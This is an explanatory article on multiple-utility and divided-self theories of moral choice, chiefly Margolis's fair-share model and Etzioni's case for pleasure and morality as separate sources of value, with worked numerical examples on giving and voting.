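# Multiple-utility and divided-self models of moral and social choice

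## Why some theorists gave one person two utilities

Multiple-utility models are theories of choice in which one person values outcomes on more than one scale. In the most common version, the person has one scale for their own interests and another for a group's interests or their moral commitments, and a rule determines what they do when the two rank outcomes differently. Economists, political scientists and sociologists proposed most of these models from the 1970s onward. They were responding to the usual economic model, in which a person has a single scale that is selfish in most applications.

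### Utility and self-interest

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water could have the function tea 3, coffee 2, water 1. Tea 30, coffee 7, water 1 would work as well, since only the order matters for predicting what that person chooses. The preferences must be consistent, however. No utility function fits a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, because tea's number would have to be both higher and lower than water's.

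Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons took utility to be happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), describes how their successors dropped the psychology and kept the function as "a convenient mathematical representation" of preferences. The older sense persists and causes trouble. Rowen and Dietrich (2004), in *Incorporating Ethics into Economics*, report a warning from the philosopher John Broome that a person may prefer chocolate to apples although apples would do them more good, so a number that tracks preference can differ from one that tracks benefit. Two-utility models depend on this difference, because they distinguish a function that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the chooser from one that fits everything the chooser does.

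Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of something. A first winter coat gives its owner a lot of utility, and a fifth adds very little. A person who divides a budget between two uses therefore does best by moving money to the use where the last dollar adds more utility, until it adds the same amount in both.

Nothing so far makes the person selfish. Selfishness came in as a separate premise, which Francis Edgeworth made the first principle of economics in 1881: "every agent is actuated only by self-interest." Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, has some sympathy with Edgeworth. Any consistent pattern of choice fits some utility function, so the claim that people maximise utility has no empirical content until someone specifies what they get utility from. Edgeworth's premise does specify this, so evidence can count against it. If self-interest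 instead means satisfying whatever preferences one has, the claim that everyone is self-interested becomes true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a soldier who dies on a grenade to save others. Under this looser definition he was self-interested, and so was another soldier who pushed a comrade onto the grenade.

### Voting and giving

The narrow premise works well in markets but poorly for public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid, such as clean air or a flood wall. Suppose that 100 residents can each put $10 towards street lighting, and that every dollar spent gives each resident five cents' worth of benefit. If all of them pay, each gets $50 worth of benefit for $10. But each resident's own $10 brings them only 50 cents of that benefit, and a resident who keeps the money while the others pay still gets $49.50 worth. Economists call this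 free riding. A purely self-interested resident free rides, so a town made up only of such residents gets no street lighting.

In *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality* (1982), the social scientist Howard Margolis started from the observation that people often don't act as self-interest predicts. In voting, for example, a self-interested citizen should compare the cost of going to the polls with the benefit of the preferred candidate's victory multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election. If victory is worth $5,000 to the citizen and the chance is one in ten million, the vote is worth a twentieth of a cent. Half an hour of anyone's time is worth more than that, yet millions of people vote. Some political scientists add a term for civic duty to the benefits of voting. This makes the calculation consistent with people's behavior, but it doesn't explain that behavior unless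 they can say when the sense of duty is strong and when it is weak.

Voting alone would not force anyone to a second utility, however. Suppose the citizen cares about other people, and thinks the better candidate would bring $100 each to 50 million of them. The prize is now $5 billion, a one-in-ten-million chance of it is worth $500, and the trip to the polls looks sensible. Ordinary concern for others, entered in a single function, can do this work wherever the contest is close enough. (In a safe district the chance of deciding the result can be so small that even $5 billion does not help.)

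Giving is the harder case. The blog post *68. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 1* retells Margolis's example of a man named Smith, who is about to give $10 to a favourite charity when he learns that a stranger has just given it $10. The obvious explanation for Smith's plan to give is that he wants the charity to have more money. If so, he should now keep most of his $10, because the charity has already received the amount he meant to give.

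Suppose Smith cares only about his own spending and the charity's total. The stranger's $10 gift then affects him just as $10 of extra income would, because he can turn it into spending money by giving less himself. If he would normally give the charity 2 percent of any extra income, he wants the total to rise by 20 cents. The stranger has already raised it by $10, so Smith cuts his own gift by $9.80, from $10 to 20 cents. Real donors may respond a little to what others give, but far less than this.

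The size of the gift is also odd. Suppose the charity already has $50 million. If Smith thinks his tenth dollar does more good there than in his pocket, he should think the same of the eleventh, since the charity is hardly richer than before and he is hardly poorer. He should keep giving until he has noticeably less for himself, or give nothing if the first dollar was not worth giving. A person who cares only about the total will tend to give a large sum or none, and will give $10 only if the two uses of the money are almost exactly tied. Small gifts to large charities are common, so something besides the total must matter to the people who make them. Margolis concluded that people want others to have more and separately want to have done their own part.

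### Two utilities and a rule

The sociologist James Coleman, whom Margolis quotes at the start of the book, objected to saving the theory of self-interest by expanding the "self" to include a family, a town or a nation whenever a person seems to act for one. Coleman pointed out that this would make the theory "trivially true, and never disconfirmable." He wanted a theory that states the conditions under which people act for something larger than themselves. Models with two utilities are attempts to supply those conditions.

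The general form of these models has three parts. Self-interested utility, S, ranks outcomes by how good they are for the person choosing. Group-interested utility, G, ranks outcomes by how good the person thinks they are for the group. A trading rule determines the choice when the two conflict. For example, a resident with a free Saturday can either paint the kitchen or help clean up the river. If S is 5 for the kitchen and 1 for the river, and G is 0 for the kitchen and 6 for the river, then S favours the kitchen and G favours the river, so we can't predict the choice from the two functions alone. One possible trading rule is to multiply G by a fixed weight w, add it to S, and choose the option with the higher sum. The resident then chooses the river if 1 + 6w is more than 5, or w is above two thirds. Under another rule, the weight might depend on how the resident spent last Saturday.

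The model's explanatory power depends mostly on the rule. Without it, a theorist could explain any act after the fact by attributing it to whichever function, S or G, favoured it, and Coleman's complaint would apply again.

G is the chooser's own opinion about the group, and the group may not share it. The resident may believe the town needs a clean river when most of the neighbours would rather have parking. This is one of several places where Margolis broke with standard practice. Crawl Across the Ocean's *69. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (2010) lists four assumptions that Margolis found buried in conventional models: people are narrowly self-interested, they care about who ends up with which goods but not about their own part in bringing that about, they think the best thing for society is for everyone to get what they want, and they have only one utility function. Margolis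 complained that economists disown these assumptions when confronted, then go back to building models that make sense only if the assumptions hold. The second assumption makes Smith's $10 so puzzling because it leaves no room for wanting to be among the givers.

Margolis did not claim that the idea of a dual preference was new. He traced it to Plato, who distinguished the private person from the citizen. Harsanyi gave it a mathematical form in 1955, separating a person's "subjective" preferences from their "ethical" ones. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he later called these personal and moral preferences. People form moral preferences, he explained, by choosing between societies as if they had an equal chance of occupying any position in either. A rational chooser would then pick the society with the higher average utility, (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n, in which the chooser's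 own utility counts for no more than anyone else's. This gives each person something close to an S and a G, though Harsanyi's personal preferences leave room for family and friends. It does not include a rule for trading one off against the other. Harsanyi said only that moral preferences may or may not have much influence on everyday behaviour, and that they guide people's thinking in "possibly very rare" moments. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen looked instead at motives. He distinguished sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, in which one acts even though the other person's welfare does not affect one's own.

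Sen used the example of torture to distinguish sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, you feel sympathy. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, quotes Sen as calling behaviour based on this feeling "in an important sense egoistic", because relieving the other person's pain also relieves yours. If the knowledge does not affect your own welfare, but you set out to stop the torture because you think it wrong, you act from commitment. Rowen and Dietrich compare an adult who jumps into a river to save their own daughter, and gains something from her survival, with an adult who takes the same risk for an unknown child simply because it is right, and need not gain anything. A single self-interested utility function can accommodate sympathy, since the daughter's welfare is one more thing that makes the parent better off. It has no obvious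 place for commitment, so the writers who wanted a second utility relied more on commitment than on sympathy.

The distinction is less clear than the examples suggest, because the stranger's rescuer may well be glad afterwards and may have expected to be. Peacock answers that the distinction depends on the reason that moved the person, and a rescuer who expects to feel good can still have jumped for the child's sake. That seems right as a reading of Sen. It also means that two people can make the same choice, with the same effects on their own welfare, from different motives, which is a problem for anyone who can observe only their choices.

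### Working back from choices

Anyone who wants to test these models, or to use them, has to reason from what people do to what they value. A preference learner is a program that does this: it infers what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. It cannot do so from the data alone. Its designer first assumes a form for the utility function, for instance that utility depends on the price and the travel time of a journey, with an unknown weight on each. The designer then assumes a rule that links utility to choice. Since real people are not perfectly consistent, the rule is usually a noisy one, and a very common choice is the softmax (or logit) rule:

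P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, u(a) is the utility of that option, and the sum runs over every option b on offer, a included. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose that there are two options and that one has a utility higher by 1. With β at 0 the person picks it half the time, with β at 1 about 73 percent of the time, and with β at 3 about 95 percent of the time. The program searches for the weights and the β under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. (Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were, so the designer has to fix one of the two scales by convention.)

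The fit can only be as good as the assumed form, because the program attributes the effects of anything the form omits to something else. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so favours paths that go left. A program that assumes the person knows the true layout will assign value to the left edge itself. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions, one for what the person values and one for what the person expects to happen next. They prove that, under their axioms, the first comes out right even when the expectations are wrong.

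Moral motives can be missed in the same way. Isaac borrows Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. If a program records only the size of each slice, the guest will appear to prefer medium to small and also small to medium. The guest is consistent, but the program's description of the options omits whether a slice is the largest available.

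Another example is a donor who gives $10 the first time a charity calls each month and refuses whenever it calls again, having already done their part. If a program's utility function ignores past gifts, the program treats these calls as the same request, answered yes half the time and no half the time. Its best fit is a donor who is indifferent and chooses more or less at random. It therefore predicts a 50 percent chance of a gift at each call, although the donor is certain to give at the first and refuse at the second.

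Margolis's own model has a trading rule roughly like this donor's, giving more weight to a person's own interests the more that person has already given. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated pleasure and morality as separate sources of value, and other writers described two parties in conflict inside one person. Defenders of the single-utility view disagree with all of them, holding that moral motives belong in one utility function with every other motive.

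## Margolis: two utilities and a fair-share rule

To explain gifts like Smith's $10, Margolis divided Smith into S-Smith, who cares only about S, and G-Smith, who cares only about G. The two share one income and one supply of free time, so S-Smith cannot spend a dollar that G-Smith has given away. Margolis called this the fair-share model.

An appendix to Margolis's book names the two motives behind Smith's gift: goods altruism, for wanting others to have more, and participation altruism, for wanting to have done his part. They enter the model in different places. Goods altruism is in G, which a new flood wall raises by the same amount whoever pays for it. Participation altruism is in the trading rule, which depends on how much Smith himself has already given. (It is not a warm glow, a satisfaction Smith gets from the act of giving, since that would belong in S.)

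### The rule and its formula

Margolis stated the rule in the first person, in a passage that Crawl Across the Ocean quotes. The larger the unselfish share of my spending, "the more weight I give to my selfish interests" when deciding how to spend the next dollar. But the more good that dollar would do the group compared with the good it would do me, the more willing I am to spend it on the group.

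To put this in symbols, let s be what Smith has spent on himself and g what he has spent on the group. The participation ratio is g/s. Let S' be the amount by which one more dollar spent on himself would raise S, and G' the amount by which one more dollar spent on the group would raise G. The weight W says how heavily S counts against G, and it rises with g/s. (The w in the example of the river clean-up multiplied G, so a high w made the resident more generous. A high W makes Smith less generous.) Smith gives the next dollar to the group if

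G' > W × S', or equivalently G'/S' > W.

Each dollar he gives moves both sides of this comparison. He has less left for himself, so another dollar of his own spending would matter more to him, S' rises and G'/S' falls. He has also given more, so g/s rises, and W with it. He stops when the two sides meet:

G'/S' = W

Smith uses the weight he has at the time. He does not hold back today so as to have a more generous weight tomorrow.

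Crawl Across the Ocean describes the balance more simply, as the point where the next dollar is worth as much to G-Smith as to S-Smith. This in effect fixes the weight at 1, so Smith's past giving no longer affects what he does next. The economist Quiggin notes in *Egoistic Rationality and Public Choice* (1987) that Margolis argued against another simplification, combining the whole procedure into one higher-order function.

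### Smith's gift in numbers

Suppose that S is ln s, the natural logarithm of what Smith spends on himself. S' is then 1/s, so an extra dollar adds half as much utility when he is spending $100 as when he is spending $50. Suppose also that his charity is so large that his donations don't change how useful the next dollar is, so G' is constant at 0.01. Let W be 3.2 × (g/s). The theory requires only that W rise with g/s, and these functions keep the arithmetic short.

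G'/S' is now 0.01 × s, and Smith stops giving when

0.01 × s = 3.2 × (g/s)

If his income is $100, he keeps $80 and gives $20. G'/S' is then 0.01 × 80, or 0.8, and W is 3.2 × 20/80, also 0.8. If he gave $19, G'/S' would be 0.81 and W about 0.75, so he would give another dollar. If he gave $21, the figures would be 0.79 and 0.85, so he would be giving too much.

If his income doubles to $200, he gives about $61, or 30 percent. The share rises because an extra dollar for himself now matters less to him. If he still gave a fifth, he would have $160 for himself, W would still be 0.8, and G'/S' would be 1.6, so he would want to give more. If his income is $100 but his gifts do twice as much good, so that G' is 0.02, he also gives about 30 percent, or $30.

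If W is fixed at 1, past giving has no effect. The condition becomes 0.01 × s = 1, so Smith wants $100 for himself whatever his income is. With an income of $100 he gives nothing, and with $200 he gives away $100.

| | Gift when W = 3.2(g/s) | Gift when W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income $100 | $20 | $0 |
| Income $200 | $61 | $100 |
| Income $400 | $168 | $300 |
| Income $100, gifts do twice as much good | $30 | $50 |

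In the right-hand column, people of modest means give nothing, and those with more give every extra dollar. This all-or-nothing pattern made small gifts to large charities so hard to explain. Under the fair-share rule, both groups give something and keep part of any raise.

The fair-share rule also resolves the puzzle of the stranger's $10. That gift does not change G' or count towards what Smith himself has given, so he still gives $20. If his own income rises by $10, he gives about $3.40 more. No utility function that depends only on his own spending and the charity's total could produce both responses. With such a function, the increase in his giving after a $10 raise and the cut after a stranger's $10 gift would have to add up to $10, as the earlier 20 cents and $9.80 do, as long as he gave something in each case. In the fair-share example they add up to about $3.40.

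Margolis used the rising share to speculate about history. In an early society, the people most disposed to public action organise the irrigation works or the defence. When these succeed, the organisers claim part of the gain. As they grow richer, they put a larger share of their wealth into public affairs, which brings them more power and wealth. After some generations the nobles do behave more public-spiritedly than the peasants, and people take this for a difference in nature. Margolis thought that belief was false, since everyone has both an S and a G, but consistent with what people saw. He used no evidence about actual castes, and his account omits the many nobles who spent their wealth on themselves.

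### The Darwinian argument

Margolis looked to natural selection to explain why human beings would have come to weigh things in this way. Altruism is hard to explain that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes vervet monkeys whose alarm calls warn the others but draw the predator's attention to the caller. A monkey that keeps quiet gets the warnings without the risk, so callers should leave fewer offspring and eventually disappear.

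According to Quiggin and Crawl Across the Ocean, Margolis argues that some altruism towards the group is a more plausible product of evolution than pure selfishness. He also argues that altruism limited by a person's past sacrifices should survive better than unlimited altruism, since selfish people can take less advantage of it.

Help for relatives would not be enough for the first step, because G covers fellow citizens whom Smith has never met, so the argument needs selection between groups. The biologists David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson later summarized the idea in a slogan quoted by the Independent Institute: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." The Chronicle of Higher Education (2015) explains that selfishness wins within groups because success in natural selection depends on doing better than one's neighbours, and anyone who makes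 a costly gift to the group falls behind them.

Givers can become a smaller share of each group and still become a larger share of the whole population. For example, one village of 100 people might have 80 givers and 20 keepers, and a second might have 20 givers and 80 keepers. Without any giving, each person would have 10 descendants after some period. Each giver has one fewer but adds five to the village total, spread evenly over all its members. In the first village, each giver therefore has 13 descendants and each keeper 14. In the second, the figures are 10 and 11. Because keepers do better in both villages, the givers' share falls from 80 percent to about 79 in the first and from 20 percent to under 19 in the second. But the first village has grown to 1,320 people and the second only to 1,080, so the givers' share of the combined population has risen from 50 percent to almost 52.

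The gain depends on the givers living together. With 50 givers in each village, a giver would have 11.5 descendants and a keeper 12.5, so the givers' overall share would fall. The gain also cannot last if the villages stay as they are, because the givers' share falls within each village in every period. Something has to keep renewing the difference between villages. For example, villages of keepers might die out, or givers might keep moving away to live with other givers. Ordinary migration and marriage reduce the gain by making villages more alike.

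The case for a limit is also weaker than it first seems. Halving every gift halves both the giver's loss and the village's gain. Givers would still lose out when the villages are alike and still gain when they differ, only more slowly. A limit helps if each further sacrifice does the giver more harm than the last, because someone who stops in time avoids the most harmful ones. A family, for example, might give away its spare grain first and then the grain its children need. In that case, the fair-share rule has an advantage over a fixed weight. In the worked example, a fixed-weight giver hands over every dollar above $100, so the neighbours can live off the whole surplus. A fair-share giver with an income of $100 or $200 keeps more than half of each extra dollar.

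Even so, the fair-share rule is an odd defence against exploitation, because it depends on what Smith has given and not on what his neighbours have. He goes on giving his 20 percent even if they all free ride. In *Reciprocity*, the economist Sugden (1984) proposed a principle that protects people more directly. If everyone else in a group contributes at least a certain amount to something I benefit from, and I would want everyone to give at least that much, then I must give it too. I never have to give more than the others do, so I stop giving when they stop.

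According to the Independent Institute, the economist Gary Becker thought group selection was unnecessary because individual rationality could lead to altruistic behaviour. If Becker was right, evolution gives no particular reason to expect a separate G. The Darwinian argument makes limited altruism believable, but many rules would limit altruism. The argument doesn't favour one based on g/s, so support for that rule has to come from how people behave.

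### Voting

The model easily explains voting. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election made a vote worth $500 to the group. Suppose that voting takes $10 worth of Smith's time, and that a dollar to a fellow citizen raises G as much as a dollar of his own raises S. Then G'/S' is 50. With W at 3.2 × (g/s), he would stay at home only if he had already given away more than fifteen times what he had kept. The model therefore predicts that people who give very little to charity will still vote, because a vote does so much good for the time it takes. In Quiggin's similar summary of Margolis's view, voting is a very cost-effective way to help society if there is a real difference between the parties.

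Margolis described the typical voter as rather casual, which the model can also explain. Suppose that ten hours of reading would give Smith one chance in a hundred of discovering that he was about to vote for the worse candidate. Switching his vote would be worth $1,000 to the group, so the reading is worth $10 to it. At the same hourly rate as before, the reading costs him $200. G'/S' is now 0.05, so he votes without doing the reading.

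Some evidence suggests that voters think about the effects of their votes. Quiggin points out that where voting is voluntary, turnout is generally lower in safe seats than in marginal ones. Supporters of small parties also often switch to a candidate who can win. Neither pattern makes much sense if, as the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan suggested, people vote only to express an opinion.

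However, none of this requires a second utility. In *Voting as a rational choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan show that for people who care about others, the expected value of voting hardly depends on the size of the electorate. In a country ten times as large, the chance of deciding the election is about a tenth as great, but ten times as many people stand to benefit. Quiggin reached a similar result with a single utility function in which other people count for less the more distant they are from the chooser.

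Quiggin also saw a difficulty with that kind of function. If a one-in-ten-million chance of changing the government is worth $10 to a citizen, then changing it for certain must be worth $100 million, which is hard to believe of an ordinary voter. Margolis's rule eases this difficulty because W rises with every sacrifice, though it does not remove it. In the worked example, if gifts did a thousand times as much good, Smith would keep about $5.50 of his $100, compared with ten cents if W were fixed at 1. He would keep more if W rose more steeply.

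### The same person in business and in office

Economists who study politics usually assume that people are as selfish in office as they are in the market. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of this approach, called the alternative the paradox of "bifurcated man", someone who maximises profit at work and serves the public in government. They doubted that one consistent theory could describe such a person. Margolis replied that the fair-share model can, because Smith can keep the same W in both roles while G'/S' changes.

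Margolis mentioned Ford's attempt to sell safety features in the 1950s. Suppose Smith makes cars, and his W is 0.8. If he fits a safety device that buyers will not pay for, he loses customers to his rivals. The cost to him is large and few people end up in safer cars, so G'/S' might be 0.1, and he leaves the device out. Later he becomes a transport official who can have the device put in every new car if he works some late evenings. G'/S' might now be 50, so he does the work. He would seem selfish to someone who saw him only in business and devoted to someone who saw him only in office.

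Crawl Across the Ocean adds that the official's freedom comes from a lack of competition, a point Margolis left mostly implicit. The formula can account for this, since a carmaker with no rivals loses few sales by fitting the device and so should be more public-spirited than a firm in a crowded market. Similarly, an official who would lose the next election over the device should be less public-spirited than one who would not. Officials should also be more selfish about their own pay, because an official who arranges a $10,000 raise gains about what the taxpayers lose, which puts G'/S' near 1, far below its level for the safety device. Quiggin, working from the single function with declining weights, likewise expects politicians to be most selfish about salaries and perks.

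Crawl Across the Ocean also claims too much when it credits the model with predicting a well-known result in which people cooperated at very different rates in the same game, depending on whether experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The payoffs were identical, so G'/S' was too, unless the name changed what the players believed about the situation. Margolis's explanation of business and office depends on what an action would achieve, which a name alone does not change.

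### What the rule excludes

Nobody can observe W directly, so a theorist can always draw a curve that fits a single gift. If Smith gives $20 out of $100, and S and G are as above, then W must be 0.8 when g/s is 0.25, and any other gift would have implied another number. But the same curve must also fit his later gifts. As long as S is logarithmic and G' constant, the share he gives depends only on his income multiplied by G'. Doubling his income must therefore have the same effect on the share as doubling the good his gifts do, however steeply W rises. If the share rose in one case and stayed the same in the other, no choice of W could fit both.

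The model also rules out some behavior whether or not S is logarithmic. Suppose Smith discovers in December that a forgotten standing order has been sending money to his charity all year. His g is higher than he thought and his s is lower, so under the model he gives less from then on. A person who responds to past generosity by becoming more generous, with everything else the same, does not fit the model.

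Sugden also drew a stranger conclusion from the model, that Smith should generally contribute to only one cause. S-Smith would rather free ride, so any contribution to a public good comes from G-Smith, who takes a disinterested view and wants the money to do as much good as possible. One person's money rarely changes which cause needs it most, so G-Smith should give everything to the best one, which for most people would presumably be a humanitarian charity. Smith should not support his children's playgroup or his workplace union merely because he benefits from them. Parents do support their children's playgroups, and Sugden counted any general tendency of this kind as evidence against Margolis.

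The model also implies that Smith should give less to a cause when others give more to it. Sugden's example is an office Christmas party to which everyone has contributed £5. If the others raise their contributions, the party needs Smith's money less, and G-Smith should move some of it elsewhere. Sugden's own principle implies that he may feel obliged to match them. (If the party needed a minimum sum to go ahead at all, the others' money could make Smith's more useful, and the two theories would be harder to tell apart.)

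A defender of Margolis could answer the point about playgroups by saying that Smith's group is the playgroup. The model is loosest in how it defines the group, and a sceptic would do better to press this point than the shape of W. Quiggin objects that Margolis takes the group to be the nation without saying so, when it could as easily be the human race, farmers, or the international working class. Sugden notes that Margolis does not try to explain what is in G or how it relates to S, so the model has no implications for whether voluntary giving will supply too little of a public good. If a theorist can name the nation as Smith's group when he votes and the playgroup when he bakes for its cake sale, the theory becomes as hard to refute as the expanding "self" that Coleman complained about.

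What counts towards g is also open to argument. Smith may or may not feel that his taxes are part of his share. The book has an appendix on coerced and voluntary spending, so Margolis was aware of the problem. The period over which g is counted matters too, because a donor who starts counting afresh each month will behave differently from one who remembers a large gift for ten years. Anyone testing the rule has to settle both questions before looking at what people gave.

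### Neither selfish nor exploited

In later work Margolis called the theory NSNX, which *Cognitive Anomalies and Experimental Economics* (2005) spells out as "neither selfish nor exploited". In the worked example, Smith feels neither selfish nor exploited when he gives $20, the amount that balances the formula. If he gave only $10, G'/S' would be 0.9 and W about 0.36, and he would feel that he was not doing his part. If he gave $40, G'/S' would be 0.6 and W above 2, and he would feel that others were taking advantage of him.

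The emphasis changed along with the name. Some choices fit no version of the original model because they are worse for both the person and the group. For example, a player might be able to put a dollar into a common pot that pays back $2 to that player and $2 to everyone else. Keeping the dollar is worse on both S and G, so no value of W makes it the better option. Margolis's 2005 paper discusses experimental results of this general kind, in which people act against both their own interests and any concern for others they could plausibly have.

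In the paper, Margolis attributes the players' choices to a misreading of the situation, which he compares to the mistakes people make in two famous puzzles. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and most choose wrongly. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and most people wrongly believe that switching to the remaining door would make no difference. A laboratory game offers few of the cues people use to recognize what sort of situation they are in, so players may respond as if they were in a more familiar situation that resembles it. Margolis warns that the same could happen outside the laboratory when people face problems on a scale they have never dealt with.

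Margolis's *Cognition and Extended Rational Choice* (2007) combined this account of mistakes with the two utilities. According to its publisher, the book starts from Darwin's remarks on the origins of moral concern and a review of well-known cognitive illusions. It also extends the theory from individuals to groups, using diagrams devised by the economist Thomas Schelling. These plot what a person gets from joining an activity, and from staying out, against the number of others who have joined. Where the lines cross, a few more or fewer participants can tip the whole group toward joining or staying out. Other chapters cover norms, reciprocity and terrorism.

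The added psychology makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because when people do not give as the formula predicts, a defender can say that they may have misunderstood the game. Margolis (2004), in *Cognition and Extended (NSNX) Rational Choice*, ran into this problem with old data from two series of public goods experiments. Each of three tests supported a conjecture drawn from the model but also revealed a cognitive complication. An explanation that appeals to illusions can be tested only if the theorist can say beforehand which games people will misread and in which direction they will err.

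## Etzioni: pleasure and morality as separate sources of value

Many moral acts have little to do with the good of a group. People keep promises to the dead, fast on holy days and turn down bribes that would have harmed nobody. Margolis's G does not readily explain these acts, because it ranks outcomes by how good they are for the group. In *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*, Etzioni (1986) proposed a broader second utility, the sense of having met one's moral obligations. He argued that people pursue "at least two irreducible sources of value", pleasure and morality. His book *The Moral Dimension* (1988) expanded the argument into a programme for a new kind of economics.

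Pleasure is close to S. Morality covers much of what G covers, but Etzioni took it to be deontological, meaning that people judge an act by whether duty requires it and not only by its results. Suppose Smith has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, then learns that he could do slightly more good at the river clean-up. G-Smith would go to the clean-up, but someone who felt bound by the promise would help the neighbour. Broome (1992), in *Deontology and Economics*, agreed that people often act from moral motives and that economists need to recognise this, but expected it to change economics less than Etzioni did.

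According to Rowen and Dietrich, Etzioni also had a narrower objection to the economists' idea of rationality, which was that it includes a self-interested goal and so makes anyone who cares about others irrational. He defined people as rational if they collect information and reason soundly from it, whatever their goals.

### Three meanings of utility

Etzioni found three senses of "utility" in use among economists and argued that none of them could describe a moral act.

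Pleasure-utility is the oldest sense of "utility". It goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and means happiness or enjoyment. A person who reports a friend's fraud, and loses the friend, may get no enjoyment from it. An economist who uses "utility" in this sense would have to call reporting the fraud a mistake.

Interdependent utility adds to a person's utility the pleasure they take in other people's pleasure. It explains why a parent gives up a holiday to pay for a daughter's music lessons, and it roughly matches what Sen called sympathy. It does not explain why someone reports the fraud when doing so may please nobody they know. An economist could say that this person enjoys the thought of honest accounts. Etzioni worried that such additions have no limit, which would make the theory true by definition.

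X-utility is the purely formal sense of utility, illustrated by the numbers in the tea, coffee and water example. It involves no assumption about pleasure, so moral acts fit it easily, but it conveys very little. Imagine two diners who both order lentils instead of steak. One prefers the taste of lentils, while the other prefers the taste of steak but thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. Both have an X-utility of 2 for lentils and 1 for steak. Yet if the restaurant starts serving steak grown from cells, the second diner may well switch, and the first has no reason to.

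An economist could explain the diners' choices by including in the description of each dish whether an animal died for it, much as a fuller description of the cake slices explained the polite guest's choice. The emptiness of X-utility is therefore a good reason to say more about people's motives, but it does not show that those motives need two utility functions.

### Satisfaction and affirmation

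Etzioni distinguished satisfaction, which comes from doing what one likes, from affirmation, which comes from living up to one's commitments and need not be pleasant. Rowen and Dietrich give religious fasting as an example. A person who fasts from dawn to dusk is hungry and tired by the afternoon and would enjoy lunch. That person still finds the fast worthwhile, but enjoyment is a poor explanation of why.

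The pleasure of feeling devout surely explains why some people fast despite the hunger, but it doesn't explain why others fast out of religious duty. Suppose a pill could produce the same feeling without the fast. Someone who fasted for the feeling ought to take the pill and have lunch, but someone who fasted because their religion required it would think the pill left the duty undone. Affirmation in Etzioni's sense belongs to the second person, who may still feel devout as a result of having done the duty but would not accept the feeling as a substitute for it.

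This also distinguishes affirmation from a warm glow. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because the pill does not exist and both people keep the same fast and may describe it in the same words.

### The case that neither source reduces to the other

Etzioni bases part of his case on how moral motives feel. In *The Moral Dimension* he held that a person with a moral motive feels that they must act, thinks that anyone else in their position should do the same, and acts out of duty, not for a reward. A smoker with a craving may also feel that they must have a cigarette, but they don't think that everyone in their position ought to smoke. The sense that the rule applies to others therefore distinguishes moral motives better than the sense of compulsion does.

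A second argument is that a theory that counts every act as a search for pleasure becomes circular. Etzioni (2011), in *Behavioral Economics*, describes someone who has never drunk wine and does not intend to, but suddenly buys a bottle. Some economists had reasoned that the purchase must have been rational, because otherwise the person would not have made it. They inferred a preference from the purchase and then used it to explain the purchase. Etzioni quotes the economist George Stigler, who accepted that a reason "can always be found for whatever we observe man to do" and that such reasons make utility a tautology.

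The argument fails against an economist who says in advance which pleasures count and how much. Adding a second utility does not solve the problem either, unless the theory also specifies how people trade one utility off against the other. Without such a rule, a theorist could just as easily say afterwards that the person bought the wine out of duty to a dinner host.

Etzioni also pointed to the stress and delay that people experience when the two sources conflict, which he took as signs that they are separate. A person torn between a well-paid job abroad and a promise to look after a sick parent may lie awake for weeks and keep putting off the decision, while a person who can't decide between two films can toss a coin and forget about it. If pleasure and morality were amounts of the same thing, a close decision between them should be easy to live with, since little would be lost by getting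 it wrong.

The films and the job are not a fair comparison, though, because much more depends on the job. People also lose sleep over which of two houses to buy, where duty seldom matters, because uncertainty about how each would turn out is enough to make the choice hard. To support Etzioni, moral conflicts would have to cause more stress and delay than other choices that were equally important, equally close and equally uncertain.

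Calling pleasure and morality "irreducible" could mean that they differ in kind or that they cannot be weighed against each other. Etzioni's arguments mostly support the first claim, that duty is not a kind of pleasure, which is plausible. But motives that differ in kind can still be commensurable. Hunger is not a kind of loneliness, for example, yet people choose between eating and seeing friends.

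### Two experiments

The references in Etzioni's 1986 article include a study of guilt published in 1969 by the psychologists Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross. Participants played a teacher who pressed a switch whenever a learner made a mistake. The switch sounded a buzzer for some participants and appeared to give the learner an electric shock for others. The learner was working with the experimenters and received no shocks. Afterwards the learner asked each participant to make telephone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees. About a quarter of those who had used the buzzer agreed, compared with about three quarters of those who thought they had given shocks.

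Later experimenters have repeatedly found that guilt makes people more willing to help, though usually by less than this. The result fits Etzioni's idea that people who have failed in a duty want to put things right, but it also fits the simpler idea that they feel bad and want to feel better. In 1973 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and two colleagues led participants to damage a student's research data by accident, and gave some of them money or praise before they were asked to help. Those people helped no more than people who had done no damage. If a little money can substitute for a good deed, the guilt worked much like any other discomfort, and relief from discomfort belongs in S.

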